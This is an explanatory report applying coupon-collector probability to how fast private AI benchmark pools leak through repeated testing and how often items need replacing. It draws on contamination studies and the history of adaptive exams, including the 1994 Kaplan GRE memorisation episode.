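# Coupon-collector bounds on leaks from a rotating held-out test pool, and how often the pool must be refreshed

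## Held-out pools, leaks and the question of rotation

A held-out evaluation pool is a private collection of test questions from which a benchmark's operator draws a sample each time it tests an AI system. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its scores should show how well a system handles questions it has not seen before. But each test sends some questions to a machine the operator does not control, and copies may end up in a stranger's files or in the text developers use to train the next model. The pool therefore becomes less useful as it is used, and an operator who wants to keep it going has to decide how often to replace its questions. The coupon-collector problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to get one of every item in a set, gives a way to calculate how quickly testing exposes the pool.

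### Why operators hold questions back

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data or in material that the model can look up during the test. Public tests can hardly avoid it, because developers train language models on text from much of the web, where these tests are published. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, with an unpublished set of the same kind. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for some popular model families. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models write out whole test questions, with answers, that were not in the prompt.

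Close copies belong in the definition because training on them has much of the same effect as training on the originals. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which use different wording but the same logic, so that learning to solve the copy is enough to solve the test item. They gathered semantic duplicates from the published training data of the Olmo 3 model and ran them through filters that several AI developers use. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, so a developer can clean its data in good faith and still train on close copies of a good part of the test.

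The clause about looking things up covers agents that search the web while they answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, which is built from medical exams, the agent they studied most closely could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it retrieved a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. The effect on overall scores was at most about 4%.

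*M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, points out that auditors can sometimes detect contamination afterwards, but nobody can undo it. Operators therefore try to prevent it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which operators keep a public set for quick experiments and a private set to which commercial vendors have only restricted access, and routinely update the questions.

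A secret test that never changes can still leak, because it has to be sent to whoever takes it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student leaves the room partly remembering a few questions, whereas a model that runs on its developer's servers receives the full text of every item, which the developer may log. If the whole test is sent every time, the logs from a single run could contain all of it.

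Serving only a sample of the pool limits how many questions any one test can leak. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built a bank of about 220,000 exam questions in Chinese and served 1,000 of them per run, which is less than half of one percent. The bank was private during the study and has since been published. Replacing questions removes the ones that leak anyway. It also helps with a problem that can arise without a leak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that happen to suit it.

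Outsiders cannot easily check results on a private test, and a test that keeps changing takes constant work and makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, as Al-Lawati and colleagues concede. Operators would rather not replace items more often than they must, so it is worth calculating how often that is.

### Items, sessions, draws and coverage

An item is one test question or task, together with its answer or grading rule. The pool consists of n live items, meaning items the operator may still serve. A session is one evaluation run, which serves g distinct items from the pool. An exposure occurs whenever the operator serves an item to a system or person outside its control, whether or not anyone keeps it.

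A collector is whoever accumulates items. A draw is one event in which a collector obtains one item, possibly one it already has. The capture probability, q, is the chance that a collector keeps an exposed item, so if all g items in a session go outside, the session produces g × q draws on average.

The difference between an exposure and a draw matters in practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning and calls one of its task sets "semi-private". In the second version of the test, this set has 120 tasks, which carry some risk because they have already passed through commercial services, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The policy in the foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, but still allows for the possibility of limited leakage over time. The agreement lowers q without changing the number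 of exposures.

In June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required that it keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports. Anthropic's reason for the rule was to detect misuse spread over many sessions, and it stated in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it never trains on enterprise data without explicit permission. It restored zero retention for eligible customers at the start of September, a reversal that Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes to pushback from enterprises. The same tasks would have gone to the same servers under either policy, but the chance that a copy would survive there changed. An operator can count exposures exactly, but it has to guess q because it cannot observe that chance directly.

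Pool coverage is the share of live items that the collector holds. Served coverage is the expected share of the next session's items that the collector already holds, and it is the measure that bears on the next score. The two are equal if the operator picks items at random with equal chances, but they can differ if the operator favours some items. For example, a collector who holds five of ten items has a pool coverage of 50%, but a served coverage of 100% if the operator uses only those five in the next session.

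### Two kinds of collector

One kind is the scraper, a program, company or group of people that stores whatever items it can get. Its coverage is the part of the live pool that it has stored. It can keep drawing items as long as the pool is in use, and its coverage falls only when the operator retires an item it holds.

The other kind is a model, which holds an item if the item was in its training data, whether or not the model can recite it. After its training cutoff, no leak can add to the model's coverage through training, and replacing an item it holds lowers that coverage. The refresh policy in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on deliberately obscure programming languages, relies on this. Its developers promise at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. They will write each batch from scratch after the refresh date, so that no earlier model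 can have trained on it.

That protection applies to one model at a time. A successor has a later cutoff and may take in everything that leaked between the two cutoffs, including logs of the operator's tests on the earlier model. A developer's successive models therefore behave much like a scraper that updates its files only at each new cutoff. Web search makes models and scrapers even harder to distinguish, since a model that can search has access to whatever a scraper has posted, regardless of the model's cutoff.

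### How items get out

An item can reach a collector by several routes.

- The operator tests a model through an outside service, and the service logs the prompts. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of published research, counted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks that researchers had sent to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that allowed further training on them.
- The model under test passes the item on. A model with web search may put the question into a search engine, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps search switched off for this reason.
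- The operator publishes examples to show what the test looks like. Any example that is still live has leaked on the day of publication, so the developers of *M-GATE* release only examples that are not part of the live test.
- Somebody posts the item on a web page, and crawlers pick it up. Wang and colleagues found medical exam questions spread over exam-preparation sites, forums, repositories and social platforms.
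- People who sit the test copy it. In 1994 about 20 employees of the test-preparation firm Kaplan memorised much of the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the admission test for many American graduate schools, in a few weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).
- Other people build new datasets from leaked copies. A developer who excludes the original benchmark by name may still train on the derivative, or on the outputs of another model that did.

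Most of these routes leak a few items at a time, so a model of separate draws suits them, but the model does not cover theft of the whole pool at once.

The Kaplan episode is a real-life case of the coupon-collector problem. The computerised GRE gave each candidate a selection of questions from a pool. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* reports that, before the test's launch in 1993, two researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran it, wrote that they feared a group of candidates would memorise different parts of the pool and combine them. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests and is critical of ETS, but its account in *ETS and Test Cheating* draws on the sworn deposition of ETS's president, Nancy Cole. Kaplan had shown ETS portions of 200 questions. Cole was concerned that so few people had come away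 with so many questions, and that the tests they took had overlapped so much.

Overlap wasted some of the memorisers' effort, since a question they had already seen added nothing to their list, but it also meant that the next candidate to read the list would find much of the exam familiar. ETS suspended the test, then limited how often it ran, and later said that it used enough separate pools to defeat a team of memorisers.

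### Ten items in a hat

Suppose someone draws a card at random from a hat containing ten numbered cards, writes down its number, puts it back, and repeats. The coupon collector's problem is to find how many draws it takes to list all ten numbers. *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem* (Cruciani and Dudeja, 2026) traces the problem to Abraham de Moivre in 1708. It is usually described in terms of a shopper who wants the full set of coupons from cereal boxes. Here, the hat is the pool of test items, and the list is the set of items the collector holds.

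The first card is always new. Once the list has five of the ten numbers, the next draw is a repeat half the time. When only one number is missing, nine draws in ten are repeats, and the last card takes ten draws on average. The collector needs an average of about six and a half draws to get five numbers and about 29 to get all ten. Half the pool therefore leaks in less than a quarter of the time the whole pool takes, so an operator needs to watch for more than the date when the last secret item leaks.

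Suppose each session serves three of the ten items and the collector keeps half of what it sees. Each item then has a 15% chance of capture per session, and after four sessions the collector holds about 48% of the pool on average. These figures are calculated for an idealised pool. No published work appears to apply the coupon-collector problem to leaking test pools, and nobody has measured such figures on a real benchmark.

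Now suppose the operator occasionally replaces a card in the hat with one that has a new number. The old number stays on the collector's list but no longer counts towards coverage. Cruciani and Dudeja study a closely related game in which the collector keeps losing coupons at random, and one of their applications is a web crawler whose stored pages go out of date. New draws raise coverage and replacements lower it. The operator sets a coverage cap, θ, and wants to know how often it must replace cards to stay within it.

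One answer is to rotate on a schedule, replacing items at a steady rate that keeps coverage under the cap regardless of what has leaked. Another is to retire each item once it has been exposed, or never expose it, so that nothing a collector holds can appear in a later session. A third is that coverage is the wrong target, because leaked items can raise scores on items that never leaked. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half.

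## How fast random draws cover a fixed pool

An operator needs to know how fast an unchanged pool leaks before deciding how often to replace items. In the simplest model, a collector draws one item at a time from a fixed pool of n items, and each draw is equally likely to produce any of them, regardless of earlier draws. Real sessions serve items in batches, and some items may come up more often than others, but the calculations for those cases build on this one. The worked figures are calculated from the formulas, mostly for a pool of 1,000 items.

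### Collecting the whole pool

De Moivre's early solution gave the exact probability of collecting every item within a given number of draws. Attrill and Garoni recount in *The clumsy coupon collector's problem* (2026) that the English politician Francis Robartes had apparently put the question to him as a betting game with a many-sided die. Laplace had an effective solution by 1780, according to *Exchangeable pairs and Poisson approximation*. In that version, someone drops balls at random into n boxes and wants to know how many balls are needed for, say, a 95% chance that no box stays empty.

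Some of the later work takes its vocabulary from paper cups. In the 1930s the Dixie Cup Company let children trade its lids for pictures of circus characters, and later of film stars and baseball players, as *The Coupon Collector's Problem Revisited* (2014) recounts. *The Double Dixie Cup Problem* (Newman and Shepp, 1960) works out how many cups it takes on average to get two or more full sets of pictures. *On a classical problem of probability theory* (Erdős and Rényi, 1961) shows how the number of draws varies around its average when n is large.

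The average itself is easy to find by splitting the collection into stages. Suppose the collector holds k of the n items. The next draw is new with probability (n − k)/n. An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so the wait for the next new item averages n/(n − k) draws. Adding up these waits from k = 0 to k = n − 1 gives

E[T] = n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = n·H_n

where T is the number of draws needed to complete the collection, and H_n, the n-th harmonic number, is the sum in brackets. For large n, H_n is close to ln n + 0.577, with ln meaning the natural logarithm. For 1,000 items the average is 7,485 draws, or about seven and a half draws per item.

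The length of one stage has no effect on the length of the next, so the variances add up too. The total, which Attrill and Garoni give as a classical result, is

Var(T) = n² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) − n·H_n.

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to n and is about 1.28n for a large pool. For 1,000 items it is 1,279 draws. The wait for the last item accounts for about 61% of the variance.

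### How early or late the collection can finish

The average of 7,485 draws does not show when an operator can be nearly certain that everything has leaked. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of methods for studying algorithms that make random choices, applies several standard inequalities to this question. Markov's inequality uses only the average, and it puts the chance of needing at least x times the average at no more than 1/x. With this bound, guaranteeing at most a 5% chance that any item remains unleaked takes about 150,000 draws. Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance, which lowers the figure to about 13,200.

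A simpler argument does better than either. It follows a single item instead of the collector's progress. One draw misses that item with probability 1 − 1/n, so t draws in a row miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^t, which is slightly less than e^(−t/n). The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The chance that at least one of the n items is still missing is therefore at most n·e^(−t/n). Setting t = n ln n + cn gives

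P(T > n ln n + cn) ≤ e^(−c).

Every further n draws cuts this bound by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For 1,000 items, n ln n is 6,908, and a risk of 5% requires c to be about 3. The operator can therefore be 95% sure that everything has leaked after about 9,900 draws.

The union bound counts an outcome with two missing items twice, so it could be wasteful. The limit that Erdős and Rényi proved shows that it wastes very little for large c. As n grows,

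P(T ≤ n ln n + cn) → exp(−e^(−c)).

This is the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random values. *Dynamically accelerated cover times* (Maziya, Cocconi and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument for why it appears here. If the draws arrive at random moments, one per unit of time on average, instead of at fixed steps, then the time until the collector first gets a particular item is exponentially distributed with mean n, and the times for different items are independent. The collection is complete at the latest of these n times, so the probability that it is complete by time t is (1 − e^(−t/n))^n. At t = n ln n + cn this equals (1 − e^(−c)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−c)) as n grows.

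After n ln n + cn draws from a pool of n items, the number of items still missing roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events, with mean e^(−c). The limiting probability that the collection is complete is the probability that this count is zero, exp(−e^(−c)). After 6,908 draws from a pool of 1,000, one item is still missing on average, and the chance that none are missing is about 37%. For 95% certainty, the limit gives 9,878 draws, only about 25 fewer than the union bound.

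The collection might also finish unusually early. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* gives a bound for this side too, and notes that nobody had published a good one before 2011. For any c ≥ 0,

P(T < (n − 1)(ln n − c)) ≤ exp(−e^c).

The proof uses the fact that each draw produces only one item. If the collector is known to hold item 1, it is slightly less likely to hold item 2, because at least one draw produced item 1 instead. The probability of holding all n items after t draws is therefore at most the product of the n separate probabilities, each of which is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t. For 1,000 items, the chance of a complete collection stays below 5% until about 5,800 draws.

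This guarantee has little practical use. After 5,800 draws, the operator can be 95% sure that at least one item is still secret, but should expect only about three secret items to remain.

### Most of the pool leaks early

An operator who plans around the completion time will act far too late, because three secret items are too few for a useful test. Once k of the n items have been drawn, the average wait for a new one is n/(n − k) draws. This stays close to one draw while most of the pool is unseen, then rises steeply. In a pool of 1,000, the first 500 items take an average of 693 draws, or 9% of the draws needed to cover the whole pool. The last 100 take 5,187 draws, or 69%. The last item alone takes 1,000 draws, about as many as the first 632 items.

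Covering the first half of the pool takes a smaller share of the total time as the pool grows, from 22% for the ten cards in the hat to about 5% for a pool of 220,000 items, the size of the LLMEval-Fair bank.

Leaks inflate scores long before the whole pool has leaked. Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen items correctly and every leaked item correctly. With random draws, its expected score is 60% plus two-fifths of the percentage of the pool that has leaked. That makes 64% after 105 draws, 80% after 693 and 96% after 2,303. The assumption about leaked items is pessimistic, but the medical search agent that Wang and colleagues studied came close to it. A four-point gain can change the order of two models on a leaderboard, and under these assumptions it takes about one-seventieth as many draws as leaking the whole pool.

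The completion formula is still useful when a collector wants a particular set of items. Newman and Shepp give a formula for collecting k specified items out of n, which averages n·H_k draws when one copy of each is enough. Suppose a collector wants the 100 hardest items in a pool of 1,000. It will need 5,187 draws on average, compared with 105 for any 100 distinct items.

### Covering a share of the pool

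The expected coverage after t draws follows from the same argument about a single item. Each item escapes all t draws with probability (1 − 1/n)^t, so the collector holds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t. Averages can be added even when the events depend on one another, which means that this is also the expected share of the pool that the collector holds:

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^t ≈ 1 − e^(−t/n).

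Setting the coverage equal to a cap θ and solving for t gives

t ≈ n·ln(1/(1 − θ)).

*Caching under Content Freshness Constraints* (2017), which studies web caches whose contents go out of date, adds up the waiting times for the first k distinct items and finds that collecting them takes n(H_n − H_(n−k)) draws on average. For large n, this is close to n·ln(n/(n − k)), the previous formula with θ = k/n.

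| Share of the pool held | Pool of 120 | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 220,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 draws | 105 | 23,000 |
| 50% | 83 | 693 | 152,000 |
| 90% | 276 | 2,303 | 507,000 |
| 99% | 553 | 4,605 | 1.01 million |
| All items (average) | 644 | 7,485 | 2.83 million |

The smallest pool is the same size as ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, and the largest is the same size as the LLMEval-Fair bank. The similarity is only in size, because neither benchmark leaks one random item at a time.

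For any cap below 100%, doubling the pool doubles the number of draws needed to reach the cap. When the cap is low, repeats delay reaching it only slightly. Covering 10% of a 1,000-item pool takes 100 draws without repeats and about 105 with random drawing. With a cap of 90%, repeats raise the number of draws from 900 to 2,303, but few operators would want to keep using a pool with so many of its items already drawn.

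These are counts of draws, but an operator can count only exposures. *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem* (Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues, 2015) adds a "null coupon", which uses up a turn but never enters the collection. An exposed item that nobody keeps has the same effect. If the capture probability is q, the number of exposures needed is about the number of draws divided by q. A collector that keeps one exposed item in ten would need about 1,050 exposures, instead of 105, to reach 10% of a 1,000-item pool.

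Anceaume and colleagues also prove that collecting any given number of distinct items is fastest when all items have equal odds. The table therefore shows the worst case for pool coverage among pools that leak through independent single draws, although uneven odds can still make served coverage worse.

### How far coverage can stray from its average

An expected coverage of 50% would be a poor guide if the real figure could easily be 30% or 70%. In this model it cannot. McDiarmid's inequality, or the method of bounded differences, applies to a quantity that depends on many independent random choices, provided that changing any one choice can move the quantity only a little. In this case the choices are the t draws. Replacing one draw with another changes the number of items held by at most one, so the probability that this number exceeds its average by s or more is at most

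exp(−2s²/t).

At 693 draws, the bound falls to 5% when s is about 32. An operator with a pool of 1,000 items can therefore be 95% sure that the collector holds fewer than about 533 of them.

The true margin is much smaller. McDiarmid's inequality allows for every draw to shift the count by a whole item, but many changes to a draw would have no effect, such as swapping one repeat for another. *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation* (2019) gives the exact variance for the version with balls and boxes, where an empty box corresponds to a missing item. If μ = n(1 − 1/n)^t is the expected number of missing items, the variance of that number is

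μ − μ² + μ(n − 1)(1 − 1/(n − 1))^t.

For 1,000 items and 693 draws, the variance is about 77, so the standard deviation is about 8.8 items. The number of items held has the same standard deviation, because the numbers of items held and not held always add up to 1,000. If the distribution is roughly normal, the 95% margin is about 14 items, less than half of what McDiarmid's inequality gives.

McDiarmid's inequality is even looser at the start. After 105 draws, the collector has made about five repeats on average, and the number of distinct items drawn can vary only through the number of repeats. Its standard deviation is about two items, whereas the inequality gives a margin of 12 or 13.

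Once the number of draws t exceeds the pool size n, a different general bound is tighter than McDiarmid's. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* explains that the standard bounds for sums of independent variables also hold for negatively correlated ones. The variables recording which items are held are negatively correlated, since holding one item makes holding another slightly less likely. The bound is therefore exp(−2s²/n), with n in place of t. After 2,303 draws from a pool of 1,000, this reduces the margin from 59 items to 39, although the true standard deviation is only about eight.

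An operator may prefer to use the margin to set a deadline. To be 95% sure that no more than half of a 1,000-item pool has leaked, it should act after about 665 draws instead of waiting for the average of 693. A bound in the proofs of *Caching under Content Freshness Constraints* gives an earlier deadline of about 615 draws. For a tenth of the pool, the same bound gives about 80 draws, which is no help because leaking 100 items takes at least 100 draws.

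All these margins apply when the operator knows exactly how many draws have taken place. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) compares the true variance for a fixed number of draws with simpler substitutes, including one in which the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution. In the Poisson version, whether the collector holds one item is independent of whether it holds another. With 1,000 items and an average of 693 draws, the standard deviation is 15.8 items, compared with 8.8 for exactly 693 draws. The larger figure is more realistic for an operator who has only an estimate of the average draw rate.

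Even so, chance matters much less than the capture probability q. Suppose an operator has counted 1,386 exposures from its pool of 1,000 items. Expected coverage is 50% if the collector keeps half of what it sees, but 29% if it keeps a quarter. The difference is about 200 items, more than ten times the standard deviation. The operator needs better evidence about q to narrow that difference, and a sharper inequality would not help.

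### When one copy is not enough

A scraper needs only one copy of an item, but a model may have to be trained on the item several times before its answers change. Experiments would have to measure how many times. If that number is m, the corresponding probability problem is how many draws it takes to get at least m copies of every item.

The staged argument does not work for this problem, because the chance that a draw is useful depends on how many copies of each item the collector already has. Newman and Shepp found an exact formula by another method:

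E[T_m] = n × ∫ [1 − (1 − S_m(x)·e^(−x))^n] dx, for x from 0 to infinity,

where S_m(x) = 1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(m−1)/(m−1)!. The formula is easier to follow if the draws again arrive at random times. When the collector has an average of x copies per item, any particular item has fewer than m copies with probability S_m(x)·e^(−x). The expression in square brackets is then the probability that at least one item is still short. *Some new aspects of the coupon-collector's problem* goes beyond the average and gives the complete distribution of the waiting time.

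For a fixed m and a very large pool, the average is close to

n × [ln n + (m − 1)·ln ln n + C_m].

Erdős and Rényi found that the constant C_m is 0.577 − ln((m − 1)!). They also showed that the chance of finishing within n ln n + (m − 1)·n ln ln n + cn draws tends to exp(−e^(−c)/(m − 1)!), which reduces to the earlier limit when m = 1. Because ln ln n grows much more slowly than ln n, each further set takes far fewer draws than the first when the pool is large enough.

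A pool of 1,000 items is too small for this approximation to be accurate. For two copies of every item, the approximation gives 9,418 draws, while the exact integral gives about 9,860. For three copies, the figures are 10,657 and about 11,900. When the required number of copies, m, is large, it is better to use m × n draws, where n is the pool size. The total approaches this value because nearly all items then have similar numbers of copies.

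The formula for partial coverage extends in the same way. After t draws, the expected share of items with at least m copies is about 1 − S_m(t/n)·e^(−t/n). For a pool of 1,000, that gives these numbers of draws:

| Share of the pool held | One copy needed | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 532 | 1,102 |
| 50% | 693 | 1,678 | 2,674 |
| 90% | 2,303 | 3,890 | 5,322 |
| All items (average) | 7,485 | 9,860 | 11,900 |

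Requiring a second copy of each item lengthens the time needed to collect the whole pool by about a third. With a cap of 10%, the operator can allow about five times as many draws if the collector needs two copies instead of one, and more than ten times as many if it needs three, because few items come up repeatedly early on. When the average number of copies per item, x, is small, the share of items with at least two copies is only about x²/2.

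An operator should be careful about relying on this extra time, because the calculation assumes that each copy comes from a separate draw. That assumption fits Newman and Shepp's example of two children who trade cardboard pictures and each want a full set, because the pictures are hard to duplicate. A leaked test question is easy to copy, and if ten other websites repost it, it can appear many times in a model's training data after a single leak.

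## Batches and popular items

An evaluation serves its questions in batches, and no question appears twice in the same batch. Batching has little effect on how fast a pool leaks, so most of the results for single draws still hold. Operators also have reasons to use some questions more than others, and this uneven use has a large effect because a collector with a small part of the pool may hold nearly all of the next test. The figures again come from formulas for an idealised pool, with 1,000 items unless another size is given.

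### Sessions instead of single draws

Suppose each session serves g distinct items, picked at random from the n in the pool, and the collector keeps all of them. Any particular item turns up in a session with probability g/n. Putting that in place of 1/n in the single-draw formula gives, after s sessions,

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − g/n)^s.

With 50 items per session, the collector captures on average 5% of the items still secret each time. The collector holds about 10% of the pool after 2 sessions, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45.

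Fourteen sessions make 700 draws and cover 51.2% of the pool, while 700 single draws would cover 50.4%. The gap is small because 50 single draws would contain only about one repeat among themselves. Most repeats are of items drawn in earlier sessions, and batches don't prevent those. The standard deviation is also nearly the same, at about nine items after 14 sessions.

If the collector keeps only a share q of what it sees, qg/n replaces g/n in the formula. If q is 10%, average coverage reaches 10% after 21 sessions instead of two. The average is the same whether the collector keeps a random tenth of every session or all of one session in ten, but the second makes the outcome less predictable. Keeping a random tenth of every session will usually put coverage between 8% and 12% after 21 sessions. If a provider instead logs only one session in ten, but in full, there is an 11% chance that nothing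 has leaked by then and a 15% chance that the collector has four or more sessions, which cover at least about 19% of the pool.

Mathematicians call this version of the problem "group drawings". Athreya, Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2023), in *On a Generalisation of the Coupon Collector Problem*, study a broader game in which the collector may want every pair or triple of coupons that can turn up together. In the simplest case, where it wants single items, their result for a large pool is that holding a share θ takes an average of about

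(n/g)·ln(1/(1 − θ)) sessions.

This is the single-draw formula divided by g. It gives 14 sessions for half of the worked pool and 46 for nine-tenths, one more than the exact calculation gives.

For the whole pool, Berend and Sher (2026), in *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem*, find an average of

(n/g)·H_n − ((g − 1)/2g)·H_n

sessions, give or take an amount that stays bounded as n grows. The subtracted term is the benefit of having no repeats within a session. In the worked pool it brings the average down from 150 sessions to 146. The benefit grows with the size of the session, so it matters most for small private sets. If each session served 500 of the 1,000 items, the collector would have everything after about 11 sessions instead of 15.

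*Extremal distributions for (a:b)-cuts in hypergraphs and the coupon collector's problem* (Zderzhikov and Shabanov, 2026) proves that, when g divides n, the collector finishes soonest if the operator splits the pool into fixed, non-overlapping test forms and picks one at random each session. With 20 forms of 50 items, leaking the whole pool takes 20·H_20, or about 72 sessions, half as many as when each session draws its items at random.

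Expected coverage after any number of sessions is the same, since each item still has a 5% chance of appearing in any session. But the items in a fixed form leak together. After 14 sessions, the next model has a 51% chance of receiving a form that the collector holds completely and a 49% chance of receiving one that is entirely new. With random sessions, the collector would already hold about half the items in every session. An operator using fixed forms would therefore see some badly inflated scores among uninflated ones, which at least makes the problem easier to notice.

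### A small part of the pool can be most of the test

An operator might try to slow the leak by changing only one question between sessions. Athreya and colleagues conjecture a formula for this case, with support from simulations. For single items, it implies that full coverage takes g times as many sessions as with fresh random ones, or 50 times as many in the worked pool. But anyone who kept the last session's questions already holds at least 49 of the next 50, so served coverage is at least 98% even when pool coverage is only about 5%.

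The same gap appears, less obviously, whenever some items come up more often than others. If p_i is the probability that a draw produces item i, the average pool coverage after t draws is

1 − (1/n)·Σ(1 − p_i)^t,

where Σ means the sum over all n items. This is highest when all the odds are equal. Making one item more likely means making another less likely, and the extra draws go to an item that the collector probably holds by then. Equal odds also make collection fastest, as Anceaume and colleagues proved, and Berthet (2017), in *Contributions to the Generalized Coupon Collector and LRU Problems*, proves that no other odds do as well.

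An operator who watches only pool coverage could conclude that uneven use protects the pool. But the next session will favour the same items, so served coverage has to weight each item by its chance of being used:

served coverage = Σ p_i·(1 − (1 − p_i)^t).

Suppose 100 popular items receive 90% of the draws and the other 900 share the rest. After 500 draws, the collector holds about 99% of the popular items and 5% of the others, which is 15% of the pool, compared with 39% under equal odds. But because the popular items will also make up 90% of the next test, the collector already has about 90% of that test.

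| Pattern of use, after 500 draws | Pool coverage | Served coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All items equally likely | 39% | 39% |
| 20% of items get half the draws | 36% | 49% |
| 10% of items get 90% of the draws | 15% | 90% |

The model in the earlier example, which answers 60% of unseen items and all leaked items correctly, would score about 96% on the pool in the bottom row. An operator who estimated the inflation from pool coverage would expect a score of 66%.

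Popular items also make served coverage rise faster at first. In the pool with 100 very popular items, it reaches 10% after about 13 draws and 50% after about 89, compared with 105 and 693 under equal odds. After about 2,600 draws, the uneven pool has the lower served coverage because its rare items stay secret for so long, but by then the collector holds more than 92% of the next test in either case.

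If each session serves 50 items from the same pool, 45 from the popular 100 and five from the rest, pool coverage is 8% and served coverage is 63% after two fully captured sessions. Pool coverage would still be below a 10% cap.

### Adaptive exams for people

Designers of computerised exams met this problem decades ago. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. It can measure ability with fewer questions because few of them are far too easy or too hard for the candidate. Some questions become popular because they are especially informative about many candidates.

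Early supporters expected adaptive tests to be more secure. In 1983 Bert Green compared the pool to a dictionary that students receive before a spelling test, and said that anyone who can learn all of it deserves the high score. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, checked this expectation against the first decade of use, when testing programmes gave more than three million adaptive exams. He reports that 15% to 20% of a pool commonly supplied more than half of the questions, so a student could learn a small part of the dictionary and still know over half the words on the test. The middle row of the table is close to this pattern, although it treats all the popular items as equally popular, which real ones are unlikely to be.

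A larger pool may not solve the problem, because the program may keep selecting the same informative questions and leave most of the new ones unused. In *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000), Wainer found that, with the controls then in use, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. Writing twice as many questions costs roughly twice as much, so he judged this too expensive.

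Exam researchers often measure the problem by overlap. *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) defines the overlap rate as the average share of questions that two candidates have in common. The overlap rate is also the served coverage of a collector who holds only one session.

The natural benchmark is a test that uses all its items equally. Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, prove that the number of items shared by any group of randomly chosen candidates then follows the hypergeometric family of distributions. These distributions describe draws without replacement, such as the number of aces in a hand of cards. For two candidates, the chance of sharing exactly k items is

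C(g, k)·C(n − g, g − k) / C(n, g),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average is g²/n. In the worked pool, two sessions share 2.5 of their 50 items on average, and about 97% of pairs share five or fewer.

For uneven use, an item's exposure rate is the share of sessions in which it appears. If S² is the variance of these rates across the pool, the average overlap rate is

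g/n + (n/g)·S².

The first term is the unavoidable overlap, which is 5% in the worked pool, and the second is the extra overlap from favouring some items. In the pool with 100 very popular items, the total is 41%, so two candidates would share about 20 of their 50 questions.

Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, examined how much damage organised thieves could do under three ways of selecting questions. They found that it could be very severe, especially when the thieves took the test early in the pool's life. A list of questions stolen early is useful in every later session until the operator changes the questions.

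The most vulnerable method chose the question expected to reveal the most about the candidate's ability, with Sympson-Hetter exposure control as a safeguard. When the selection rule picks a popular question, the program uses it only with a certain probability and otherwise moves on to another. This limits how often any one question appears, but the rule still selects informative questions most often, so many of them may end up close to the limit. A thief who memorises those questions knows most of what the next candidate will see.

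### Kaplan and the GRE

The Kaplan episode tested such an exam in practice. The most detailed account comes from the federal judge in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd.* (Motz, 1997). ETS launched the adaptive GRE in November 1993 and used one pool continuously until the start of October 1994, when it switched to another. In May 1994, it had assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools at once.

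In August, Kaplan's GRE product director, Jose Ferreira, took the test and sent three colleagues to do the same. He later testified that their reports made him question whether the test had enough questions or varied them enough. Three more employees took it between 28 October and 15 November, after the pool changed, and gave him lists of the questions they remembered, which overlapped heavily. Kaplan then recruited 15 more people in different parts of the country, who took the test in late November and early December. Ferreira ended up with about 200 questions then in use.

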